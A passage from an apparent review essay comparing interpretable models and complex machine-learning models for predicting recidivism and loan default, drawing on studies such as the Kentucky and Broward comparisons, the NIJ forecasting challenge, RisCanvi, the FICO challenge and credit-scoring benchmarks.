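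Many of those steps may reflect outcome noise. If 10,000 borrowers are split evenly among 256 bins, each bin holds about 39 people. With a true risk of default of 30%, the observed default rate in a bin has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so neighboring bins will often differ by chance. According to *SeqMaestro*, curves are uncertain where data are sparse.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces for pairs of features are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret. He replaces them with a few smooth bumps, each defined by a height, a center, a tilt and four widths. In his main tests, a model had 15 bumps, or 120 numbers plus a constant. On bicycle rental data, its typical error was 66, compared with 100 for an EBM without pair terms and 49 for one with them. The simpler surfaces therefore captured much of the interaction, but not all of it.

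*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) is stricter. It predicts yes-or-no outcomes and allows each numeric feature at most one low cut-off and one high one. On six data sets, including medical and credit records, its AUCs were 0.003 to 0.017 lower than those of EBMs without pair terms and 0.004 to 0.040 lower than XGBoost's. The easily readable model was therefore only slightly less accurate in most of these tests.

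Smoothing and simplified displays can also make a model look simpler. One method in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) builds curves from 200 rounds of one-question trees, smooths them three times, and displays a curve as a straight line if a line fits it well enough. A later version accepts any line that explains more than 70% of the variation in the curve. Another method prints a linear formula with one slope for a feature, while a hidden EBM captures the threshold that the formula leaves out, so a reader who checks only the formula has not checked the model that makes the predictions.

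When an EBM matches boosted trees, that is evidence that accurate predictions from the data require few interactions between variables, but not that a model small enough to fit on an index card would do as well. The same is true of Hoadley's scorecard.

### Help from tabular foundation models

Some recent methods use a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many tables, to guide a more interpretable model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses one to choose an EBM's interaction terms. The method masks different combinations of features, estimates which groups of up to three features jointly affect the foundation model's predictions, and passes the most frequent groups to the EBM. The paper compares nine ways of choosing interactions on 79 data sets, all with fewer than 2,000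 records and ten features. On the classification tasks, its method had a better average rank (3.05) than FAST (3.81). Ranks don't measure the size of the improvement, and the advantage shrank as the EBM included more interactions. Terms with three features are also harder to display than pairs.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, instead give each person a separate linear formula. They first fit one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole data set. For each new person, they find the 400 training records whose representations in the foundation model are most similar to that person's, and fit a linear correction to the errors on those records. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models. Across 386 tests with at most 1,600 training records, the method's accuracy averaged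 1.1 percentage points lower than the foundation model's.

On ten of the data sets, the shared formula alone was right 76% of the time, compared with 90% with the local corrections. The weights for a given person show how each feature contributes to the linear score, but they do not explain why the method chose those 400 records. Even a feature with zero weight can change the prediction by changing which records count as similar. A court or bank that used this method would need to run the foundation model for every new case, so it could not replace the model with a printed score.

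## What does the evidence on recidivism show?

In the largest comparison, covering about 250,000 Kentucky defendants, additive models ranked people almost as well as boosted trees, while the shortest point scores did noticeably worse. Most smaller studies have found no clear difference between the methods. Several well-known studies compare simple models with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that is probably not very complex itself.

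### Twelve outcomes in two places

Wang and colleagues predicted six kinds of new charge (any, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanor) within six months and within two years. They used the same twelve tasks for 1,954 defendants in Broward County and for defendants in Kentucky. The features were mostly age and criminal history.

The researchers compared five standard methods with four that they considered interpretable. The standard methods were two kinds of penalized logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, random forests and XGBoost. The interpretable ones were CART trees, explainable boosting machines (EBMs), RiskSLIM point scores and "additive stumps", which are step functions fitted by a lasso-type logistic regression on at most 15 features. Nested cross-validation kept the choice of settings separate from the final test. The table gives AUCs for the two-year tasks:

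| New charge | Broward: better of forest and XGBoost | Broward: best interpretable | Kentucky: XGBoost | Kentucky: EBM | Kentucky: additive stumps | Kentucky: RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.748 | 0.708 |
| Violent | 0.676 | 0.673 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.770 | 0.744 |
| Drug | 0.722 | 0.716 | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.708 |
| Property | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.761 |
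| Felony | 0.647 | 0.655 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.757 |
| Misdemeanor | 0.629 | 0.636 | 0.744 | 0.735 | 0.729 | 0.701 |

On Broward's two-year tasks, Wang and colleagues report that the best interpretable model and the best standard method differed by 0.3 to 1.7 AUC points, where a point is 0.01. The interpretable model was ahead for property, felony and misdemeanor charges. The best standard method was itself a logistic regression on four of the six tasks. The interpretable models led on four tasks when compared with only forests and XGBoost, as in the table. They trailed the best standard method on every six-month task, by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

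The Broward sample is too small to tell whether differences of this size are real. A single method's AUC typically had a standard deviation of two to five points across test folds. Only 9% of defendants had a new drug charge within two years, so each fold contained about 36 such defendants.

In Kentucky, the standard deviations were mostly below 0.6 points, and XGBoost performed best on all twelve tasks. Its lead over the best interpretable model was 0.7 to 0.9 points at two years and 0.4 to 1.5 points at six months. In predicting any new conviction within two years, the EBM's improvement over an AUC of 0.5 was 97% as large as XGBoost's.

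A larger sample should help complex models find small real patterns, and the contrast between Broward and Kentucky is consistent with that. But the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, because Kentucky's outcome counts only charges that led to conviction and its records lack some of Broward's features. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing a method's performance across the two places.

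### How short can the model be?

RiskSLIM trailed XGBoost by 2.7 to 5.1 AUC points on Kentucky's two-year tasks. Its score for predicting any new conviction uses only earlier arrests, not age, and sorts a quarter of a million people into four groups. It still achieved 80% of XGBoost's improvement over chance. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a seven-factor point score that Kentucky's courts already used, did marginally better than RiskSLIM, with an AUC of 0.711.

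The additive stumps model for the same task has 28 steps on 14 features, so it fits on a page but is too long to add up mentally. It adds 0.68 to the total for a second earlier arrest, a further 0.35 for a third, 0.39 for a pending charge and 0.34 for a missed court date in the past two years. Most of the other steps are smaller, and those for age are all below 0.13. The model had an AUC of 0.748 and achieved 96% of XGBoost's improvement.

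These weights suggest why RiskSLIM did so much worse. One RiskSLIM point always adds 1 to the total, but only one of the 28 weights in the stumps model is above 0.4. Most of the useful features are too weak for a full point, so RiskSLIM has to omit them or give them too much weight. FasterRisk avoids this by scaling the weights before rounding, but Wang and colleagues did not test it. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against RiskSLIM's very short scores than against point scores in general.

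The study also provides little evidence about sparse trees. In Kentucky, the CART trees were five to ten levels deep. A ten-level tree can have up to 1,024 leaves, so their AUC of 0.746 for any new conviction does not show that a readable tree would do as well. In Broward, where trees were limited to five levels, CART trailed the better of the forest and XGBoost by about five points. The study did not test any method that optimizes the whole tree.

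The researchers also didn't tune every method equally. In Broward they tried 240 combinations of settings for XGBoost. In Kentucky they tried six for XGBoost and only one for the EBM, because the EBM took so long to fit. More tuning could have widened or narrowed XGBoost's lead in Kentucky.

Moving to a different place affected performance more than the choice between these models did. Wang and colleagues trained models in one place and tested them in the other, using only shared features. In predicting any new charge within two years in Broward, the standard methods lost 3.5 to 6.0 points when trained on Kentucky's records instead of local ones. When models trained in Broward were tested in Kentucky, the standard methods lost 5.1 to 8.6 points and the interpretable models lost 4.6 to 12.0. Hand had argued that the small advantages of complex models tend to disappear when the population changes.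 Here, the advantage mostly shrank but did not reverse, with the Kentucky-trained XGBoost models between 0 and 0.9 points ahead of the best interpretable ones in Broward at two years.

### What a tie with COMPAS means

Much of the public argument about simple models has concerned COMPAS, which uses a secret formula and some of 137 possible inputs to score defendants from 1 to 10. In Wang and colleagues' Broward data, the AUC for predicting any new charge within two years was 0.631 for COMPAS, 0.624 for RiskSLIM's three-item score and 0.664 for the EBM.

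Other researchers had already found that very small models could match COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues developed CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. According to Wang and colleagues, Angelino's team found that COMPAS was no more accurate than very simple models based on age and criminal history. In 2018 Dressel and Farid reported that a linear model with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS.

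These results show that most of the 137 inputs add little to a forecast, but they are weak evidence about complex models. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in courts, notes that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS point to a roughly linear, additive formula. If that is right, the small models matched another simple model. They also had an advantage because researchers fitted them to Broward's records. By contrast, COMPAS appears to have been developed for people on parole, but Broward used it for defendants awaiting trial.

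Studies that include random forests or boosted trees are more informative. In 2017 Zeng and colleagues applied SLIM, the forerunner of RiskSLIM, to older records of released prisoners and compared its yes-or-no predictions with those of other machine-learning methods. Wang and colleagues cite the study as showing no clear benefit from black-box models. Jung and colleagues found that short weighted checklists led to bail decisions about as good as those based on random forests, although nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

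Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the evidence is "mixed" on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. One study they cite, by Duwe and Kim, compared methods in ten scenarios. Newer algorithms predicted better, but the gap between the best and worst methods was small.

### An open contest

Researchers who prefer simple models may not try as hard with complex ones. A contest with cash prizes reduces that problem, because each team has a reason to make its own method work. More than 70 teams entered the National Institute of Justice's 2021 forecasting challenge, which used the Georgia parole records.

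The teams received about 18,000 records with outcomes and had to forecast a new arrest for another 7,807 people. There were three rounds, one for each year after release, and each round left out people already arrested in an earlier year. The judges used the Brier score. In White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, the institute's staff compared the winners with simple benchmarks, such as giving each man the average arrest rate for his race and age group. The Brier scores for men were:

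| Forecast | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall arrest rate for everyone | 0.2148 | 0.1879 | 0.1641 |
| Best demographic benchmark | 0.2100 | 0.1865 | 0.1616 |
| Least accurate prizewinner | 0.1922 | 0.1685 | 0.1534 |
| Most accurate prizewinner | 0.1900 | 0.1542 | 0.1463 |

All the winners beat the benchmarks, but this does not show that complexity helped, because the benchmarks did not use criminal history, which even Burgess's 1928 score included. A fair test would have compared the winners with a well-built point score or additive model that used the same records.

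In the first year, the nine prizewinning entries for men were very close in accuracy, and the least accurate achieved 89% of the best entry's improvement over the demographic benchmark. In the National Institute of Justice's official results, a few neighboring places differ only in the fifth or sixth decimal place of their scores, but more often they differ in the third or fourth. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) recounts a remark at a meeting of the winners that their scores often differed only in the fifth or sixth.

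White, Rief and colleagues read the reports of 25 winning entries and concluded that simpler models did practically as well as complex, carefully tuned ones. Seventeen entries used tree-based methods, mostly boosting, ten used neural networks and seven used regression. Many used more than one method, and 17, including the winning entry for men in the first year, combined several in a single forecast. At least one prizewinner relied on lasso regression with newly constructed features.

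This supports the view that very different methods reach similar accuracy, but it does not show that a model with few variables would too. White, Rief and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this. The contest did not reward using fewer variables, and most teams appear to have used all that were available.

Andrew Wheeler, whose team MCHawks had the best score among small teams for predicting men's recidivism in the second year, wrote that machine-learning models need very large data sets, and that with about 20,000 records regression comes close to tree-based methods. He suspected that simple regression weights would probably not have won a prize but would have been good enough to use in practice. His team deliberately biased its forecasts so that nobody counted as high risk, which avoided a penalty in the contest's separate fairness category. Some of the published scores may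 therefore understate what the teams' models could do.

The winners were much further apart in later years. The least accurate prizewinner for men achieved only 56% of the best entry's improvement over the benchmark in the second year and 54% in the third. White, Rief and colleagues regard even these differences as too small to matter in practice, but their own illustration makes the second-year gap look large enough to matter. It is equivalent to replacing 269 of about 4,700 perfect forecasts for men with guesses of 50%.

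Part of that gap may come from a flaw in the data. From the second round, the records included facts about each person's supervision, such as the percentage of days employed and the number of jobs per year. These were averages over three years of supervision, so they included events after the forecast date. A team called IdleSpeculation tried to recover the numbers behind the averages and found that the denominator of jobs per year, which reflects time spent under supervision, was an important predictor. That time could itself depend on whether the police arrested the person. IdleSpeculation came second among large teams for men in the second year and first in the third. White, Rief and colleagues warn that such "leakiness" may have made some variables look more important than they would be in practice. Because the first round had no supervision data, it is a better guide to how much modeling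 skill can add.

### Catalonia's prison releases

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It applies logistic regression to 43 features. Twenty are fixed, such as age at first offense, and 23 can change, such as education. Staff consider the resulting risk level when advising on parole and prison conditions. An outside audit in 2024 recommended replacing the model with CatBoost. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tested whether a point score would do as well.

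Singh and Castillo first had to establish who had reoffended. The official definition requires a return to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release, so someone who goes back for an older crime doesn't count. They wrote a program that applies these legal rules and checked it against official labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. The program determined outcomes for 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 39% of which ended in reoffending.

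Singh and Castillo used only some of these releases. The test set was the 1,881 people released in 2019. The training set had 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014, plus 1,958 from 2015 to 2018. The later group included only people who had reoffended, because Singh and Castillo were imitating an analyst in 2019, who would know about recent reoffenders but could not yet confirm that anyone released after 2014 had stayed out of prison for five years. As a result, about 55% of people in the training set had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test set.

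The point scores came from SLIM. Every feature took the value 0, 0.5 or 1, with higher values meaning more risk, and could earn 0 to 9, 25, 50 or 100 points. No feature could earn negative points, so progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. Singh and Castillo imposed the same condition on CatBoost. The test results, including those of a "lowest-risk" policy, were:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
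|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used | 55.3% | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Point score (SLIM) | 70.0% | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Lowest risk among 78 point scores | 70.6% | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders whom the model classifies correctly. Predicting that nobody will reoffend gives a balanced accuracy of 50% but an ordinary accuracy of 71%, higher than either SLIM or CatBoost achieved.

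CatBoost's lead of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,881 people, the sampling error in each model's balanced accuracy is about one percentage point. CatBoost had led by 2.3 points on the training data, so most of that lead did not carry over to new people. We would expect this if a flexible model had learned chance patterns or patterns specific to the earlier years.

The unusual training sample may also have affected the comparison. Everyone in it who left prison after 2014 was a reoffender, so any feature that became more common over time would look like a sign of reoffending. Both models wrongly flagged about 26% of non-reoffenders in the training data and well over 40% in the test data. CatBoost might pick up such false signs more easily because it is more flexible, which would have put it at a disadvantage. Singh and Castillo report that training only on the fully observed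 years gave lower accuracy.

The coding of the features also limited how much CatBoost could gain. A feature with only three values leaves little room for a nonlinear effect, so CatBoost's possible advantage lay mostly in interactions between features. Singh and Castillo also judged the models mainly on yes-or-no predictions. RisCanvi's low balanced accuracy partly reflects a high threshold for calling someone a risk, and without AUCs it is hard to tell how much worse it was at ranking people by risk.

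Singh and Castillo then looked for other point scores that were about as accurate but had smaller differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They collected 78 whose training error was within one percentage point of that of the scores they started from. On average, two of these scores gave the same prediction for 91% of people in the test set, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. By a formula in the paper, average agreement between pairs could be as low as 54% for 78 models that each have an error rate of about 35%. The 91% figure is for agreement among point scores, not agreement with CatBoost.

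The scores differed considerably in the points they gave to each feature, but their predictions differed mainly for people near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo proposed resolving these cases in the prisoner's favor, by using the lowest risk that any of the 78 scores gives him. This matched CatBoost's balanced accuracy and wrongly flagged far fewer people, though it missed more reoffenders. They suggest that it worked partly because lowering everyone's predicted risk helps correct for the lack of recent non-reoffenders in the training data.

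### The hundred people at highest risk

AUC and balanced accuracy measure performance across a whole population, but some agencies can act on only a few cases. In Johnson County, Kansas, a mental health team could contact 100 people a month to try to keep them out of jail. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) therefore judged each model by how many of the 100 people it ranked highest had a new jail booking within a year.

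The data came from linked records from the jail, police, ambulances, the health department and the county's mental health center. At any time, about 27,000 people qualified for a forecast because they had left jail in the past three years. Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the test for every month from January 2013 to May 2018, training the models only on earlier data each time. Random forests were consistently better than logistic regression and simple rules.

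In the final test, 82 of the 100 people the forest ranked highest had a new booking, almost five times the average rate. This was 12% better than ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year, which implies about 73 for that one-feature rule. About nine more correct choices out of 100 would help a team with limited time. A complex model can keep this kind of advantage on a noisy task by finding a small group whose outcomes are unusually predictable.

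The simple models were weak, however. Rodolfa and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings for the forest but only eight for logistic regression, which gave each feature a single weight. Their other rules used one feature or a few thresholds. They had tried single decision trees earlier and dropped them after finding no gain, but the final comparison included no additive model with steps and no optimized point score. Recent release from jail and age at first booking were both strong predictors, and their effects could easily be nonlinear, which a single weight would miss. The study shows that forests beat plain logistic regression at the top of the ranking, but not whether a sparse additive model would have matched them.

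### Violence, and samples too small to tell

Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of complex models for predicting violence and found AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. They judged 31 of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Guidelines recommend more than 20 violent outcomes per feature for such models, but half of the 40 models reviewed had fewer than ten. Only three studies tested a model on people from another place or period, and the study with the AUC of 0.99, for an XGBoost model from Brazil, was not one of them.

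The review by Kozhevnikova and colleagues cannot show whether complex models predict violence better than simple ones, because it excluded interpretable models. They nevertheless advise using regression for routine records with a moderate number of features, where they think complex models are unlikely to do better. They cite a study by Etzler and colleagues in which a random forest predicted sexual reoffending no better than logistic regression. That study had 46 reoffenders and 37 features, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Zeng and colleagues had far more data, with 6,455 violent reoffenders and 48 features, and their boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.72.

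Kentucky has so many records that a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the small gaps between models there. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest instead that machine learning gains most from nonlinear patterns, which are less common in the few facts courts record than in images, sound or text. The results for plain logistic regression support this. With one weight per feature and no interactions, it had an AUC of 0.745 for any new conviction within two years, achieving 95% of XGBoost's improvement over chance. Outcome noise spread evenly across defendants would have shrunk both models' improvements by the same factor, so it cannot by itself explain why they were so similar. Risk in Kentucky seems to have been close to additive in the recorded features, unless outcomes were noisiest for the people for whom interactions mattered.

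## What does the evidence on loan default show?

On FICO's home-equity records, additive models predicted default as well as boosted trees and neural networks. But in benchmarks covering many data sets, the best complex methods beat logistic regression by about three to five AUC points, and complex methods also did better in studies of millions of loans. The simple model in these comparisons was usually a plain logistic regression rather than a well-built additive model.

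### The FICO challenge

FICO released the home-equity records in 2018 for its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. FICO asked entrants to build a complicated black box and then explain how it worked, on the assumption that no interpretable model could be as accurate. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and Radin (2019) describe how Rudin's team ignored the rules and submitted an interpretable model instead. The entry won a FICO Recognition Award.

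The model has two layers. The team sorted the 23 features into ten groups, one of which contains three measures of how long the applicant has held credit. Within each group, step functions assign points to each feature, and a logistic formula converts the total into a preliminary risk of default. A second logistic formula combines the ten preliminary risks into a final one. The team also constrained some effects to one direction, so that a longer credit history, for example, could never raise the predicted risk. A single-layer version adds up the points for all 23 features together, without grouping them.

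Chen and colleagues compared both versions with standard methods by tenfold cross-validation. They fitted each standard method twice, first to the original features and then to yes-or-no features like those in the additive models. The table gives some of the AUCs:

| Model | Original features | Yes-or-no features |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | | 0.805 |
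| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Neural network, eight layers | 0.750 | 0.792 |
| CART tree | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

On the original features, XGBoost led logistic regression by 1.1 points. When logistic regression could use step functions of those features, it gained 3.0 points and the lead disappeared. Part of that gain may come from missing values, which the original columns record as −7, −8 or −9. With only one weight per feature, logistic regression would treat these codes as very low numbers.

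The top five results are effectively tied, since each AUC had a standard deviation of two to three points across the ten test folds. The two-layer model was significantly better than CART, random forests, ordinary boosted trees and some of the neural networks, but Chen and colleagues do not list XGBoost among the methods that the two-layer model significantly outperformed.

Some of the complex models may have been poorly fitted. XGBoost gained 1.8 points from the yes-or-no features, even though these features added no information and its trees set their own cut-offs, so it was probably overfitting the original columns. The random forest did worse than a single CART tree, which is unusual because averaging many trees normally helps. Better tuning might have put a complex model slightly ahead.

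The data also suited simple models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original entry, noted that each of the 23 features was meaningful by itself and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. One feature, the external risk estimate, already combines several signs of risk into a single number. As with Hoadley's scorecard, much of the work of finding nonlinear patterns was done before anyone fitted a model.

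The additive models in the table have step functions for 23 features, so they would not fit on an index card. Rudin said in her 2026 keynote that she and her colleagues also matched black boxes on these data with scoring systems that fit on a single slide.

FICO's researchers reported that the biggest benefit of machine learning was how efficiently it produced highly predictive models. They warned against using it in the broad lending market without constraints from human experts. FICO sells scorecards that rely on such experts, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

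### Benchmarks on many data sets

In 2015, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues published the standard benchmark for credit scoring, which compared 41 methods on eight sets of consumer loans. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) reports that ensembles, which combine many models, ranked best, particularly random forests and mixtures of different methods. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) puts the gain from ensembles at three to five AUC points.

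In 2021, Björn Rafn Gunnarsson and colleagues tested whether deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was worth adopting for credit scoring. They argued that it was more promising for bringing in new kinds of data, such as text, than for fitting the model itself. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 study among several in which boosted trees generally beat neural networks trained on a single table. This agrees with Rudin's view of neural networks, but the boosted trees were also complex models.

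Baesens and colleagues then ran a larger comparison of their own, with 33 methods on 14 data sets ranging from 1,000 to 532,428 loans. They tuned the conventional methods separately for each test. The tabular foundation models needed no tuning, because they read the past loans as examples and predict the new ones directly. The averages for some of the methods were:

| Method | AUC | Brier score |
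|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model | 0.764 | 0.125 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.133 |
| T2G-Former, the best conventional neural network | 0.749 | 0.131 |
| Random forest | 0.739 | 0.136 |
| XGBoost | 0.725 | 0.135 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.144 |

CatBoost's AUC was 3.5 points higher than logistic regression's, consistent with the earlier benchmark. TabPFN-3's was 5.0 points higher than logistic regression's, and it was higher on all 14 data sets. Logistic regression achieved 86% of CatBoost's improvement over chance and 81% of TabPFN-3's. In Kentucky, plain logistic regression achieved 95% of XGBoost's improvement in predicting new convictions, so nonlinear patterns seem to matter more for loans.

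In her 2025 essay, Rudin dismisses many small performance advantages in academic papers as products of uneven preprocessing or repeated runs. That explanation is less convincing here, because Baesens and colleagues prepared the data by the same rules and the advantage over logistic regression was consistent.

The comparison does not directly test Rudin's claim, because none of the 33 methods was an additive model, a scoring system or an optimized sparse tree. The logistic regression did not use steps. If steps helped as much on these data sets as they did on FICO's, an additive model would almost match CatBoost but trail TabPFN-3 by about two points. The fitting procedure also mattered. XGBoost and CatBoost are both boosted trees, yet their AUCs differed by 2.4 points, more than twice XGBoost's lead over logistic regression.

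### A scorecard with curves that still lost

Kanziga and colleagues used a stronger baseline on records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan. Their scorecard was a logistic regression on "weights of evidence", a standard method in banking. The analyst divides each feature into ranges and replaces every value with the logarithm of the share of all non-defaulters who fall in that range divided by the share of all defaulters who do. For example, a range that holds 20% of the non-defaulters and 10% of the defaulters gets ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69. Each feature's effect on the score is then a step function, but its shape is fixed before the regression is fitted.

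This scorecard had an AUC of 0.719, while XGBoost had 0.775. The gap of 5.6 points is larger than the average gap in either benchmark, so letting a simple model fit curves does not always bring it close to a complex one. Overlapping features may have contributed to the gap, because the Taiwanese records include payment status, bills and payments for six consecutive months, and weights of evidence set the shape of each feature's curve separately. An additive model that fitted all the curves together might have done better.

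Kanziga and colleagues then added a boosted model that corrected the scorecard's errors. This hybrid had an AUC of 0.776, almost the same as XGBoost's, and a Brier score 23% lower than the scorecard's. The lower Brier score partly reflects how they fitted the scorecard. They gave defaulters and non-defaulters equal total weight, which makes predicted risks too high when only 22% of customers default. The hybrid's calibration step would correct this.

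Koklev tested a milder simplification by constraining boosted trees to fit obvious rules, such as never lowering the predicted risk when a borrower has more debt relative to income. Across five data sets, this typically reduced the AUC by less than 0.2% on large data sets and by about 2% to 3% on smaller ones. The smallest test set had only 300 borrowers, so some of the larger losses may be due to chance. On large portfolios, the advantage of boosted trees therefore does not seem to come from implausible rises and falls in predicted risk. Chen and colleagues' additive models satisfied similar constraints without any apparent loss in performance. A constrained boosted model can still contain hundreds of trees, so it is not much easier to read than an unconstrained one, even if its predictions are more sensible.

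### Small samples and rare defaults

If outcome noise makes complex patterns hard to learn, complex models should have a smaller advantage in small samples. Baesens and colleagues tested this by cutting nine large data sets down to various sizes. With 750 loans, CatBoost had an AUC of 0.677 and logistic regression had 0.673. CatBoost's AUC rose to 0.754 with 30,000 loans.

TabPFN-3, however, already had an AUC of 0.700 when trained on 750 loans, 2.7 points above logistic regression. Its developers had pretrained it on many artificial tables, so it did not have to learn which kinds of pattern were plausible from 750 noisy outcomes alone. This weakens the case for simple models in small samples. Noise limits how much any method can learn from one small table, but a pretrained model can also use what it learned from other tables.

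The number of defaults also matters. In a second experiment, Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters from six data sets to make default increasingly rare. CatBoost led logistic regression by 5.4 points when 15% of borrowers defaulted, but trailed it by 0.6 points when only 0.25% did. TabPFN-3 still led both at the lower rate, with an AUC of 0.718. At that rate, the Taiwanese data would contain fewer than 60 defaulters among more than 23,000 customers, so even a large data set may hold too little information to fit a complex model.

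Logistic regression's one clear advantage was that its average predicted risk was close to the observed default rate, differing by an average of only 0.08 percentage points across the 14 data sets. TabPFN-3's predictions were too low on every data set, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, and CatBoost's were too high by an average of 1.27. These errors would matter little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but a bank that used TabPFN-3's raw predictions to decide how much to set aside for losses would set aside too little. Recalibration can correct such errors without changing the ranking.

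### Millions of loans

*Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke, 2016) studied more than 120 million US mortgages, about 70% of all those issued between 1995 and 2014. Its model used 272 variables, including local unemployment and house prices, to predict how each loan's status would change over time. A loan could be up to date, 30, 60 or at least 90 days late, in foreclosure, owned by the bank or paid off early.

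The simple baseline was logistic regression, the usual model in mortgage research, which the neural network extends. Cross-validation favored five hidden layers over fewer, and the five-layer network also predicted better on loans that had not been used to fit it. The benefit of the additional layers suggests that one weight per variable was not enough.

Sirignano and colleagues found interactions between variables. Borrowers were less likely to fall behind when their homes had risen in value, and this effect was much stronger when unemployment was high. Once house prices had doubled, unemployment made almost no difference. An additive model would need a pair term for unemployment and house prices to represent this. They also report interactions among three or more variables.

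This evidence applies only partly to lending decisions. The strongest nonlinear effects concerned early repayment, which often depends on whether interest rates have fallen since the borrower took out the loan. The model also used economic conditions during the life of the loan, such as local unemployment, which a lender cannot know when someone applies. For a model that uses only application data, a later rise in unemployment is outcome noise.

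Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, also predicted mortgage default with traditional and machine-learning models. According to slides by one of them, Ramadorai (2023), the data covered 9.4 million loans from 2009 to 2013, and default meant falling at least 90 days behind within three years. The researchers compared a random forest with a "nonlinear logit", a logistic regression that can fit curved relationships. This is a fairer test of simple models than using a logistic regression with only one weight per feature.

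They also checked whether machine learning predicted better mainly by inferring borrowers' race from other information. They added race to a logit, then switched to machine learning with race still included. The switch accounted for 94% of the total improvement in AUC, so most of the gain came from the model's greater flexibility. But the machine learning model could fit curves as well as interactions, so an additive model might have captured part of the gain. The 94% is a share of the improvement, which could itself be small.

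*Predicting Consumer Default* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2019) combined a deep neural network with boosted trees, using the same credit-report information as conventional scores. The combined model ranked borrowers better than a conventional credit score and predicted default better than models based on logistic regression. The comparison with the conventional score has the same weakness as comparisons with COMPAS, because the researchers could fit only their own model to the outcome they were testing. The comparison with logistic regression is more informative, but it does not show how much of the gain an additive model with steps would have achieved.

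Average results can also hide differences between groups of borrowers. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reports that a widely used credit score fits minority and low-income mortgage applicants 7% to 9% less well than other applicants.

### What one AUC point is worth

The value of a higher AUC to a lender depends on how many defaults it avoids among the loans it approves.

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for loans, 10,000 of them would default, and the lender approves the 80,000 with the lowest predicted risk. If the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow bell curves with the same spread, the results are:

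| AUC | Defaults among 80,000 loans | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.715 | 5,555 | 6.9% |
| 0.750 | 5,046 | 6.3% |
| 0.760 | 4,894 | 6.1% |

Raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.76 avoids 152 defaults, or 3% of the total. If the lender loses $10,000 on each default, it saves about $1.5 million, or $19 per loan. It could instead keep the default rate at 6.3% and approve about 1,650 more applicants. The first two rows correspond roughly to logistic regression and CatBoost in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, and moving from the first row to the second avoids about 510 defaults, or 9%.

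Albanesi and Vamossy estimated from their own data that using their model instead of logistic regression would reduce lenders' costs by 1% to 9% and save consumers up to $1,465 a year in interest, though most borrowers would save less. These estimates depend on the baseline. If an additive model captured half of the improvement in prediction, only the other half could be attributed to the complex model.

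The same gain is worth much less to a small lender. A lender that makes 800 loans would avoid one or two defaults, but its number of defaults would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about seven, so it could not tell from its own results whether the new model had helped. Baesens and colleagues point out that a foundation model can also bring licensing fees, high computing costs and dependence on an outside supplier.

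### Why the studies disagree

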